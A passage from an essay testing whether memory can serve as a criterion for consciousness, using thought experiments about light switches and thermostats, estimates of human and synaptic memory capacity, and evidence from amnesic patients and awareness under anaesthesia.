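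Herzog and colleagues then considered the obvious fixes. Adding attention takes only one more input from a second small group of neurons. Adding cognition doesn't help much either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without consciousness. To test whether size matters, they imagined ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and saw no reason to think the line a better candidate for consciousness than three neurons.

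Complexity took more work. One proposal looks for a cluster of neurons that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network, and that have a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues answered with nine neurons in three groups of three. Each neuron's state consists of p bits. The neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote over 100 milliseconds, on the second over the next 50, and so on, halving the time for each bit. The total time in milliseconds is

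100 + 50 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200(1 − 1/2ᵖ)

which is below 200 however large p is. On paper, then, nine neurons can have as many internal states as you like. Real neurons couldn't keep up, because at p = 10 the last vote takes about 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a single nerve impulse. The example does show that the definition of complexity fails to exclude small networks. It doesn't show that anyone could grow this one.

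In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2020), Doerig, Schurger and Herzog applied the small network argument, among other tests, to 13 theories. They concluded that several are so loosely defined that they face a choice much like Block's. For example, one theory holds that a state is conscious when the system has a higher-order thought about it. If a "thought" is just a second stage of a network that registers what the first is doing, a tiny network is conscious. If a "thought" is some complex process known only from human brains, we can't use the theory to tell which other systems have it.

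### Accepting that the switch is conscious

A defender of the any-storage reading can deny premise 3 and accept that the switch is slightly conscious. Giulio Tononi accepted a similar result when Scott Aaronson described a simple network of logic gates that would count as highly conscious on Tononi's integrated information theory.

Chalmers has done much to make this kind of reply respectable. In *Consciousness and Information*, a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he considers the hypothesis that wherever there is information there is experience, and asks what it would be like to be a thermostat. His thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action, so it would have three distinct experiences with no further structure. He compares them to black, white and grey, but warns that even an all-grey visual field is far richer than any of them.

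Chalmers considers what happens to experience as animals get simpler. Mice make many perceptual distinctions and very plausibly have experiences to match. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer. If experience disappears at some point, it might stop abruptly in an animal that still perceives a fair amount. Or it might decline faster than perception does, so that some animals would have oddly little experience for what they can perceive. Chalmers finds it at least as natural to suppose that experience and perception get simpler together, and that both reach their simplest form in something like a thermostat. He also thinks it odd that a system with n elements could be unconscious when one with n + 1 is conscious. We can accept this kind of oddity for baldness because "bald" is a vague word, but he doubts that it can be indeterminate whether a system has experience.

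Chalmers doesn't regard any of this as proof. He calls panpsychism, roughly the view that everything has a mind, "very much open", and he allows that simple systems might have only some precursor of experience.

Even if Chalmers is right about thermostats, this is poor support for a memory criterion. His thermostat qualifies because it makes a distinction that its action depends on, and it can do that from the present temperature alone. The neuroscientist Romain Brette remarks in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?* that a normal thermostat has no memory. Chalmers also finds information wherever there is causation, including in a rock that expands and contracts. If all of these things have experience, then so does everything with a stored state, but so do things without one. The defender can still say that the light switch is conscious, but not that memory determines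 which things are conscious.

Switches raise a further difficulty. Chalmers asks whether a thermostat would have experience while it sat in a constant state or only while it was changing. He doesn't know, but reports an intuition that experience requires some sort of activity. A wall switch spends nearly all its time in a constant state. If experience does require activity, the switch is conscious only during the flick, if at all. But the flick is when it loses its record, so a memory criterion would instead count it as unconscious then and conscious the rest of the time.

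People come close to the any-storage reading in conversation. In *A minimally conscious program*, posted on the online discussion group Everything List, Resch (2021) asked what a program would need in order to know something. Resch thought it was easy to write a program that remembers (stores information and later retrieves it) and only slightly harder to write one that learns (changes its behaviour because of earlier inputs). Resch offered three candidates for a program that knows something: one that checks whether a pixel's red value is above 128, one that also acts on the answer, and one that also enters a different state because of it. Terren Suydam replied that if a program has a state that changes with its inputs, it "seems reasonable to say the program is conscious in some elemental way", though only of its own state. The push-button also has such a state, so it would be conscious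 by this standard.

The other replies raised problems for such a view. John Clark had proposed a simple program for pain. The closer the number in a register comes to some value P, the more computing power the program devotes to changing it, and if the number reaches P, the program does nothing else. Telmo Menezes asked whether anyone who wrote this program and set the number to P would be guilty of torture. Clark agreed that this followed, called it bizarre, and concluded that attributing consciousness to a thing while ignoring how intelligently it behaves is no use in ethics. A participant called smitra claimed to own an analogue computer that ran the same program, made of two magnets with like poles pushed together, and asked whether the magnets felt pain. Clark didn't know, but wasn't going to worry about it because the magnets didn't behave very intelligently.

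Shevlin makes the same point more formally. Many people will give a thing some moral status once they learn that it is conscious, so it is much harder to accept that a simple robot is conscious than that it has attention or memory. This difficulty is not decisive, since we might have duties to magnets even if those duties were inconvenient. It also arises mainly for people who attribute pain to simple systems, because a thermostat could have three bare experiences without minding any of them.

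A second problem is the number of conscious subjects. On a panel of ten switches, each switch has a stored state, and so does every pair, every group of three, and so on up to the whole panel. If each of these counts as conscious, the panel contains 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 conscious systems. Herzog and colleagues ask whether two small conscious networks, once connected, would become one mind, stay two, or form several new ones. Doerig and colleagues add that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theorist needs a principled way to pick out the one that is you. Chalmers is willing to say that the others belong to different subjects, but he finds so many subjects in one brain harder to believe than a conscious thermostat. He considers restricting experience to information that is amplified enough to make a large difference to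 what happens next. A wall switch would pass that test, since a light press controls the current for a whole room.

### Denying that the switch remembers

The defender might reject premise 2 instead. Perhaps a switch has a stored state but no memory, because memory also requires retrieval, content, or someone to use the record.

Requiring retrieval does little to defend the memory criterion, because the push-button retrieves its stored bit at every press. By Resch's definitions it even learns, since earlier presses change its behaviour.

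Content is a more promising way to distinguish a memory from a switch's position. A memory of a birthday is about the birthday, but it is hard to see what the switch's position is about for the switch itself. Brette argues that only an outside observer can link a thermostat's state to temperature, because replacing the sensor with a random number generator would change nothing in the thermostat's own working. Sam N, a reader of his blog, objected that human perception can have artificial causes too, since a current injected into the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light. That is a fair reply to the sensor argument, because nobody concludes from such cases that people never perceive light.

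But Brette also suggests where content could come from. A brain might model its own signals and how they respond to its actions, much as scientists model the world. He imagines a tiny scientist inside a thermostat who sees one binary signal and can choose when to turn on the heat. By remembering how long the heat was on and when the signal changed, the scientist could discover laws connecting the two, and would end up with something like a concept of temperature.

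The content requirement excludes the light switch, but a slightly improved thermostat can still meet it. A heating controller can record how long a room takes to warm up and start earlier on the next cold morning. It then has a small model of how its temperature signal responds to its actions, and storing that model takes only a few bytes.

Requiring a user raises the same problem. If the user must be a conscious subject, the criterion is circular, but if it can be another mechanism, the controller has one. Shevlin discusses a parallel case in which an engineer connects a camera to a unit that models its surroundings, and adds a monitor that encodes sentences such as "System S is currently in visual state V". A defender of higher-order thought theory could object that these sentences aren't thoughts. Shevlin replies that this changes the question from what consciousness requires to what a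 thought requires, and that the engineer may be able to meet that requirement with another simple machine.

He adds that the protest is harder to make for a term like "global workspace", which theorists introduced largely to explain consciousness. "Thought" is an everyday word, and finding out what it covers takes independent work. "Memory" is an everyday word too, so someone who ties consciousness to memory can make the same protest, unless they have defined the criterion by stored states or bits.

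A thread on The Philosophy Forum shows how quickly this reply can fail. In *Consciousness as Memory Access*, Tyler (2018) proposed that being conscious of a thing means accessing a memory of it and a memory of how it interacts with other things, both at the same time. The user charleton objected that a computer also has inputs and accesses memory, yet has no feelings. This is an early form of the light switch objection, with a computer in place of the switch. Tyler answered that computers don't retrieve the two kinds of memory together, which denies premise 2. But in the same post, Tyler guessed that it would be relatively easy to make a computer conscious of any given thing, and harder to make it conscious of its own existence. That comes close to denying premise 3. A table with "switch down" in one column and "lamp on" in the next, and an instruction that fetches a whole row, would seem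 to meet Tyler's definition.

In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asks what kind of processing could distinguish conscious systems from the small neural network that Lloyd had proposed as a model of consciousness. The ability to report is too strong a requirement, because dogs and cats can't report but probably have experiences. The ability to think about one's experiences is probably too strong as well, because people seem to experience the fringes of their visual field without thinking about them. The remaining candidate is the ability to make distinctions and use them to control behaviour, but very simple systems can do that. Requiring complexity doesn't help either. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do, and someone who thinks consciousness requires it should likewise explain what the complexity is for.

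There may still be a suitable requirement that the cat meets and the controller doesn't, but it is up to the defender to name one.

### Limiting the claim

The other two replies give up premise 1. A defender can restrict the criterion to human beings, so that it separates people's conscious states from their unconscious ones and doesn't apply to switches. Shevlin thinks this is reasonable but unattractive. The restricted theory no longer explains what consciousness is, and it is incomplete even for people. If M produces consciousness in a person but not in a simple robot, the person must have something else that the robot lacks. The loss is especially large for a memory criterion, because much of its appeal was the prospect of using it to judge whether animals and machines are conscious.

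The defender can instead claim only that memory is necessary for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues think many proposed ingredients of consciousness are "trivially necessary rather than sufficient", and one of their examples is a kind of memory. Many researchers believe that consciousness of a stimulus arises only after several hundred milliseconds. A single neuron's membrane holds a signal for much less time, so something else has to store the stimulus until then, and looping connections can do this.

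Doerig and colleagues also describe how memory could matter without being sufficient. Suppose that memory and two other factors, A and B, together suffice for consciousness, but A and B alone do not. Memory is then an essential part of a sufficient condition, and a light switch that has memory but lacks A and B is not a counterexample. They add that anyone who claims only that a mechanism is necessary should explain how much of the difference between conscious and unconscious systems it accounts for, because the other factors may matter far more. Human consciousness also requires oxygen, for example, but nobody proposes oxygen as a criterion for it.

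The light switch is irrelevant to this weaker claim, but amnesia may be relevant. In the 2018 thread, charleton cited people with profound amnesia who are still conscious. Tyler doubted that they had lost all memory, because someone with no memory couldn't speak or know what a door was for.

### How much weight can the intuition bear?

If the argument targets the any-storage reading, it depends on premise 3, which people usually defend by saying that a conscious switch seems absurd. Chalmers replies that anyone who finds a conscious thermostat "crazy" should explain why. The reason is presumably that it lacks something experience obviously requires, but he can't see what.

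He suspects that several confusions contribute to the intuition. People may be thinking of intelligence or self-awareness, which he doesn't attribute to thermostats, when he has in mind only an unarticulated flash of experience. They may find no room for consciousness in such a simple mechanism, but he thinks they would find none in a brain either, once they understood it completely. Or they may reason that they could build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in, but parents don't put any into their children's brains either, and the children are still conscious.

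These are good reasons to hold premise 3 less firmly, but the objection doesn't need certainty. If T is true, then either the switch is conscious or it lacks M. So the probability of T can be no greater than the probabilities of those two possibilities added together:

P(T) ≤ P(S is conscious) + P(S lacks M)

Someone who gives a 2% chance that the switch is conscious, and a 5% chance that its stored state isn't the right kind of thing, can give T at most a 7% chance of being true. Someone as open to panpsychism as Chalmers might start with a much higher chance that the switch is conscious, and the objection would then have little force for them.

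Philosophers disagree about whether the intuition that light switches aren't conscious should count as evidence. Shevlin describes a view, which he traces to David Lewis, that a theory of consciousness should systematise what we already believe about which things are conscious. On that view, a theory is worse if it implies that switches are conscious. Brette won't reject a theory merely because its implications are surprising, since we don't know whether anything besides a brain is conscious. Experiments don't help because, as Doerig and colleagues explain, researchers learn about consciousness by comparing cases such as a picture that a person sees and one that the person's brain processes unseen, and small networks offer no such comparison.

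Brette therefore tries to argue without relying on the intuition. He uses an example from the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes. When she twitches it again, they carry on, unaware that anything happened. Brette thinks they clearly experience nothing while frozen, and he infers that a thing in a fixed state can't experience anything either, because time has stopped for it.

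This is an ingenious argument for premise 3, but it has two weaknesses. The frozen people notice nothing afterwards, which shows only that they formed no memory of the interval. The conclusion that they had no experience already assumes some link between experience and memory. The argument also applies only to things that stay still. An electronic counter that changes a thousand times a second isn't frozen, and it has more memory than a switch.

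The intuition that a device is unconscious also weakens as the device becomes more capable. Hardly anyone doubts that a light switch is unconscious, and few would doubt it of a heating controller, but people disagree about Block's robot, which could hold a conversation as well as a person can. Each time a defender makes the memory criterion more demanding, the critic needs a more capable counterexample, which is less obviously unconscious.

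## Could a large enough memory be the dividing line?

The simplest way to make a memory criterion more demanding is to require more memory. The threshold reading does this by setting a minimum capacity, T. Its defender can put T at a million or a billion bits, far more than a light switch can store.

Human beings limit the choice of T. They are conscious if anything is, so T can be no higher than human capacity, H. It also has to be higher than the capacity D of any unconscious device:

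D < T ≤ H

If some unconscious device stores at least as much as a person, no value of T can separate conscious systems from unconscious ones. To find out whether such a device exists, we need an estimate of how much a person stores.

### How much people remember

Published estimates of human long-term memory differ by a factor of about twenty million, mostly because the methods measure different things.

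The psychologist Thomas Landauer made one of the lowest estimates of human memory capacity in 1986. As Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, instead of counting brain cells. He reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, and were tested minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory would help. To allow for good guesses, he often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the time spent learning it, and got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

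Two bits per second, for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years, adds up to about 3 × 10⁹ bits. Landauer also tried other methods, such as estimating how many words Stanford students knew. Mollica and Piantadosi report in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019) that all his estimates were of the order of 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

This figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also estimates what people have stored, whereas memory capacity is the most they could store. When Hunter objected to the estimate, Landauer titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*. Nobody has found the point at which a person can learn no more words, so his figure is best read as a lower bound on capacity.

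Memory for pictures looks more impressive. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

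They converted this into bits using a model from Landauer in which each picture gets a random code, and people make mistakes only when a new picture gets the same code as an old one. With 13.8 bits there are about 14,000 codes, and 2,500 pictures use roughly a sixth of them. A new picture matches an old code about 16% of the time. The person then has to guess and is wrong half the time, which gives the 92% accuracy. Telling apart similar objects and poses takes another four bits, for a total of 17.8 bits per picture.

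The whole set comes to 44,500 bits, or less than six kilobytes. Spread over the session, that is about 2.2 bits per second. This is close to Landauer's rate, though the agreement is less striking because the model is also his. Brady and colleagues warn that their figure doesn't give the true capacity of visual memory. The codes only label the pictures, so the model would give the same code length for coloured letters as for landscapes. Researchers who used other kinds of test found a smaller capacity, according to the review *Keeping it real*.

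Mollica and Piantadosi made their own estimate of how much an adult must store to know English. For each part of the language, they estimated a learner's uncertainty in bits before and after learning it, and took the difference. For example, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and people were right 76.6% of the time. People would score about that well if they sorted words into four levels of frequency. That takes two bits per word, or 80,000 bits for a vocabulary of 40,000.

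The best guess for the language as a whole is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with bounds of 0.8 million and 41 million bits. Word meanings make up nearly all of this. Each word takes one bit for each of 300 dimensions of meaning, which comes to 12 million bits for the whole vocabulary, while syntax takes only about 700 bits. The figure for meanings is the least certain because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of.

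More recently, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimated that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second, although their senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes, in a century. Zheng and Meister conclude that a lifetime's information and the genome would fit together on a key-chain thumb drive, as Discover Magazine reports in *The Information Entering Our Brains Dwarfs the Amount Coming Out*.

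Other researchers contest the rate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists higher ones, including 39 bits per second for speech and about 52 for cognition. But even 52 bits per second for a century is only about 20 gigabytes. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* gives a cruder estimate, which assumes that the average person knows about as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains. The encyclopaedia fits on two CDs.

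### How much synapses could hold

Estimates from anatomy are far larger. Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories by changing the strength of its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many strengths a synapse can have. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre, and measured the 287 complete spines in it. A spine is a small bump on the receiving neuron where a synapse sits, and spines with larger heads have stronger synapses.

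Occasionally one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses have the same history of signals, so if experience sets their strength precisely, they should be the same size. In 17 such pairs from three animals, the two sizes were nearly equal, typically varying by about 8% around the mean. The largest spine heads in the tissue had 60 times the volume of the smallest. That range can hold 26 sizes if an ideal observer is to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Since log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7, a synapse can store about 4.7 bits.

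Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same tissue using size classes that don't overlap. They found 24 sizes, give or take about five, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse. The lower figure allows for some sizes being more common than others. According to *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, storage capacity rises in rats after stimulation that strengthens synapses for a long time.

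For a whole brain, we have to multiply by the number of synapses, which nobody knows precisely. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. At 4.7 bits each, they would hold between 8.5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 106 to 188 terabytes. In a Salk Institute press release about the 2015 study, one of the researchers put the figure at "at least a petabyte", which would take more than five times as many synapses as AI Impacts' upper estimate. Bartol said more cautiously, in Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, that a precise measurement for the whole brain was still a long way off.

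The largest estimate, around 2.5 petabytes (2 × 10¹⁶ bits), has the least support. It comes from *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010), the psychologist Paul Reber's reply to a magazine reader. Reber started from a billion neurons with a thousand connections each and wrote that neurons combine so that each helps with many memories, "exponentially increasing" what the brain can store, but he didn't show a calculation. His numbers give a trillion connections, so each would have to store 20,000 bits, over 4,000 times what Bartol and colleagues found. Even with AI Impacts' highest count of synapses, each would have to store more than 60 bits. Reber added that we don't know how to measure the size of a memory.

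| Estimate | What it measures | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi | Knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.5 MB |
| Landauer, as Merkle reports | What people retain on tests, over a lifetime | about 10⁹ | 125 MB |
| Zheng and Meister | 10 bits per second for 100 years | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 GB |
| Bartol and colleagues, with AI Impacts' count | Distinguishable synapse sizes | about 10¹⁵ | 106–188 TB |
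| Reber | Not stated | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 PB |

The synapse figure is about a million times Landauer's. Some of the gap is knowledge that his tests didn't cover, such as skills. Much of it probably arises because a brain can't retrieve all the information that the states of its synapses could hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an ideal observer could read the state of every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons. In one model, from *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, storage grows only with the square root of the number of synapses once there are many of them, so a hundred times as many synapses store ten times as much. But the brain may also store information that synapse sizes don't capture, for example by growing new connections or even in RNA, as *Graceful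 forgetting* (2025) notes.

### The threshold dilemma

A 64-gigabyte memory stick holds 5.12 × 10¹¹ bits, about 500 times Landauer's figure for a person. If that figure is right, any T low enough to classify people as conscious also classifies the stick as conscious.

The problem is worse for young people. Suppose the threshold applies to what a system has actually learned, and people learn at two bits per second for 16 hours a day. They would need nearly 24 years to accumulate 10⁹ bits, so if T were set at that level, most university students would not count as conscious. A three-month-old baby would have learned at most about 10 million bits, which is less than a floppy disk holds.

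A defender can count synapses instead, which puts one person at 10¹⁵ bits, or about 2,000 memory sticks. A single stick is then no longer a counterexample, but anyone can match a brain by buying more storage. Even Reber's 2.5 petabytes would fit on just 125 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. According to Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would take up two exabytes. That is 800 times Reber's figure, so a data centre that could store the diagram would pass any memory threshold that a human can pass.

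The defender may protest that 125 disks in a rack are many systems, not one. That is a sensible reply, but it makes consciousness depend on how the parts of a memory are connected, which a count of bits leaves out. (The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi makes a similar point about a digital camera, whose light sensors don't affect one another.)

The same numbers are a problem for the degree reading. If more capacity always means more consciousness, then by Landauer's figure a memory stick is more conscious than its owner, even when the stick is blank. A function that rises more slowly gives the same ranking. With f(C) = log₂ C, for instance, the person scores 30 and the stick 39. If we count synapses instead, the person scores 50 and the rack of disks 54. Minsky's claim that machines could be more conscious than people doesn't imply this, because he meant records that a machine examines.

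### Are the bits comparable?

Landauer's figure is for usable memory, and it can fairly be compared with a memory stick's advertised capacity because nearly all of that capacity is usable. The stick holds about 500 times as much. If we compare raw capacities instead, we have to count physical differences in devices as generously as Bartol and colleagues counted them in spines. By that standard, dents in a car door would count too, and a door could surely have more than 26 distinguishable ones.

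A better complaint is that a bit in a brain does a different job from a bit on a disk. Someone who has seen a film remembers the plot and a few scenes and can reconstruct much more from general knowledge, while a disk stores every frame without understanding any of them. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) criticised treating memory as a storehouse judged by how much it holds, and wanted researchers to look also at how well memories match what happened. The tally has technical problems too. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reports that, in a simple kind of network, synapses can jointly carry more information about what the network has learned than they do one at a time.

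All this seems right, but it doesn't support the threshold reading. If a person's bits count for more because of what they mean or how the brain uses them, then the criterion should be meaning or use, not the number of bits.

One could also argue that the tests greatly underestimate how much information consciousness needs. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, allows 200,000 bits for each distinguishable moment of sensation. At 15 moments per second for 100 years, that makes 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits, over three times the 2.8 × 10¹⁵ that Knight calculates for the brain's synapses. Knight adds up all the moments because present experience depends on past experience. A sip of red wine is a surprise if the last sip was white, even though the taste itself is the same. Knight infers that specifying a conscious state takes information about every earlier moment, and concludes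 that the brain can't be a classical digital computer. (Knight also cites Landauer for a figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, at least ten thousand times what Merkle and Mollica and Piantadosi report.)

The inference is mistaken. A state can depend on the whole of the past without storing it, as the push-button with a latch does. If it starts from "off", its state after n clock ticks is

s = p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ … ⊕ pₙ

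where each p is 1 if someone pressed the button at that tick and 0 if not. Change any one of them and the light ends up in the other state, yet the button never stores more than one bit. Knight's total is the amount of information that goes in over a lifetime, and much less than that may have to stay. Even if Knight were right, 60 of the 20-terabyte disks would be enough.

### Would working memory do better?

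Working memory may be a better store to measure than long-term memory. Nobody is conscious of everything they know at once, and what a person has in mind at a given moment looks more like the contents of working memory, which holds very little. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller roughly estimated its capacity at seven items, and *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) lowered the estimate to about four. These items are "chunks", meaning whatever a person treats as a unit.

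A chunk has no fixed size in bits. Four random digits take 4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 13.3 bits, while four random words from a vocabulary of 40,000 take about 61. *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum post, tries to set a lower bound using the memory athlete Andrea Muzii, who memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. The post puts this at 2,016 bits or more. But five minutes is long enough to move a lot of material into long-term memory, so this figure probably doesn't measure working memory alone.

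Psychologists also disagree about whether the limit is fixed. In one experiment, people who had longer to look remembered everyday objects better than simple shapes, but later studies didn't find this advantage, according to *Which factor affects the storage of real-world object information*.

None of these numbers would make the threshold workable. Fourteen light switches have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 joint states, more than the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, so by this measure a person keeping a PIN in mind stores less than a panel of fourteen switches. Even Muzii's number would fit in about 260 bytes. Basing T on working memory therefore lowers it almost to the capacity of the light switch in the original objection.

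Working memory may not hold everything a person is conscious of, either. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, Block argues that people experience more of a crowded scene than they can describe or reason about. His argument relies on a very brief form of visual memory. According to Brady and colleagues, people can report any detail of an image within a few hundred milliseconds of seeing it, but only sparse details some seconds later. Other researchers have challenged Block's argument.

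A defender can still argue that working memory matters because it makes information available for reasoning and action. That may well be true, but it concerns what working memory does and gives no reason to pick a particular capacity as the dividing line.

### Why would a number of bits matter?

Some quantities in nature do have thresholds. A lump of uranium must be large enough to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split another nucleus. A memory threshold for consciousness needs a similar explanation. Without one, it has the oddity that Chalmers noted, since a single extra bit would make an unconscious system conscious.

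The most promising way to set the threshold is to derive it from something that a conscious system must be able to do. Suppose consciousness required knowing English. By Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound, every conscious system would then have to store at least 800,000 bits, because it takes that much information to pick out English from the alternatives. But this would only be a necessary condition, since a blank floppy disk has room for nearly all of the 12.5 million bits in their best guess and doesn't know any English.

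## Can people be conscious without forming memories, or remember without being conscious?

People can say what they experience, so the link between memory and consciousness is easier to test in them than in floppy disks. Brain damage can take away one kind of memory and leave the others, and a drug can do the same for an hour or two. If someone who lacks a certain kind of memory is still conscious, consciousness doesn't require that kind. If people can retain something without being conscious of it, retaining it isn't enough to make it conscious.

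### What amnesia takes away

The most famous amnesic patient, H.M., had severe epilepsy. To treat it, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. From then on, H.M. forgot events soon after they happened. The Nation reports that the psychologist Brenda Milner found he could still repeat a string of digits about as well as other people, so his memory over a few seconds was close to normal.

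K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he couldn't relive any event from his life, before or after the accident, or imagine one in his future. He kept most of the facts he had learned before 1981, and his language, visual perception and working memory were intact. He was polite and friendly, though quieter than he used to be. He could also reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions, even though he couldn't picture himself living through them.

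A third patient, LSJ, lost more. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that she couldn't recall a single episode from her life before her illness. She had been married for ten years but seemed unsure whether she had ever been married. She had also lost much of her general knowledge. She heard 61 clips of famous classical pieces and couldn't name the composer of any, but she kept many of her musical abilities.

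These people talked with researchers, followed instructions and answered questions about what was in front of them, which is much the same evidence we have for anyone else's consciousness. So a person can be conscious without being able to form new episodic memories or recall old ones. Budson and colleagues may be right that amnesia removes certain aspects of consciousness, but a person who has lost some aspects is still conscious.

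The cases don't show that someone could be conscious without any long-term memory, since, as Tyler noted, anyone who can still speak must have kept some. A newborn, who has learned almost nothing, would be a better test, but can't tell us what it experiences.

### The feeling of having just woken up

Clive Wearing, who became severely amnesic after a herpes infection of the brain, repeatedly wrote in his diary that he was now awake. In one entry, he wrote that his illness "has been like death till now". He seems to have believed, sometimes from one minute to the next, that he had only just become conscious.

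Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, describe three people at a hospital in Toulouse with similar experiences. All three had autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. It had inflamed the hippocampus on both sides. One man, who forgot things within seconds or minutes, felt as if he had just woken from a three-minute nap. Another realised that he was in the room but was not aware of having been there before. A woman said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today". Yet all three were awake and responsive, had no trouble with language, and could describe their experiences.

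Servais and colleagues suggest that each moment of these patients' experience was conscious but poorly connected to the moment before, so every moment felt like a beginning. They think this fits the theory of Budson and colleagues. They also cite McComas, who holds that the hippocampus is a necessary basis of consciousness because it generates the sequence of short-term memories that makes up consciousness. K.C. is a serious problem for McComas's view, because he had almost no hippocampus but a normal working memory.

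Servais and colleagues are cautious about what three cases can show. People with Korsakoff syndrome (amnesia caused by a lack of vitamin B1) or Alzheimer's disease don't typically report such awakenings, so memory loss alone may not produce them. H.M. often said that his state was "like waking from a dream", but he used much the same words each time, and nobody knows whether he had the same sudden feeling.

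When Wearing writes in his diary that he is awake for the first time, he claims both that he is conscious now and that he wasn't conscious before. We have every reason to believe the first claim. The second is almost certainly false, because a few lines earlier he had written that he was awake then, too. He had no memory of the last ten minutes, so he concluded that he hadn't been conscious during them. Anyone who wakes from an operation and says "I felt nothing" may be making the same mistake.

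### Squeezing a hand under anaesthesia

Patients who have a general anaesthetic often also get a drug that paralyses their muscles, partly to make it easier to insert a breathing tube. A paralysed patient who was conscious would have no way to show it. The isolated forearm technique keeps one hand able to move so that the patient can respond. As *General Anesthesia* explains, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before giving the paralysing drug. The cuff cuts off the blood supply to the forearm, so the drug doesn't reach it. The anaesthetist then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

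Researchers use the technique to look for "connected consciousness", meaning consciousness of the outside world. A patient who is dreaming is conscious but disconnected.

Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested 260 adults at six sites just after the breathing tube went in. Twelve (4.6%) squeezed on command, and five of those squeezed again to report pain. The researchers questioned 253 of the patients after surgery, and none could recall anything from the operation. Only seven patients went unquestioned, so at least five of the twelve who had responded remembered nothing.

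The patients who responded were younger on average (39 against 51), so Richard Lennertz and colleagues ran a larger study of people aged 18 to 40, published in 2023. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) describes the results. Of 338 patients at ten hospitals in six countries, 37 (11%) responded. Women responded about twice as often as men (13% against 6%). About half of the responders also signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, though one patient clearly remembered the surgery.

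A patient's hand can move without responding to a command, so Lennertz and colleagues also read patients a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the opposite. If the movements were unrelated to what patients heard, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. This is decent evidence that some patients understood the command, but it also suggests that a few of the squeezes weren't responses to it.

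Nobody knows how common these responses are. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (about 35%) responded, but the studies varied widely and most were of low quality. Sanders and colleagues found a far lower rate, which they call conservative. The rate hardly matters here, because if even one of these patients was conscious and formed no lasting memory of it, then consciousness doesn't require lasting memory.

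Some of these patients were asked how they felt and answered that they were in pain. We would accept that answer from a patient who was awake and couldn't speak, and I see no good reason to reject it because the patient doesn't remember it later. It is still hard to rule out that patients who can only squeeze a hand processed the command without experiencing anything, like Block's imaginary superblindsight patient, who has access without experience.

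### Forgetting an experience

A person can report an experience afterwards only if they had it, stored it and can retrieve it. The chance of a report is therefore a product:

P(report) = P(experience) × P(stored, given experience) × P(retrieved, given stored)

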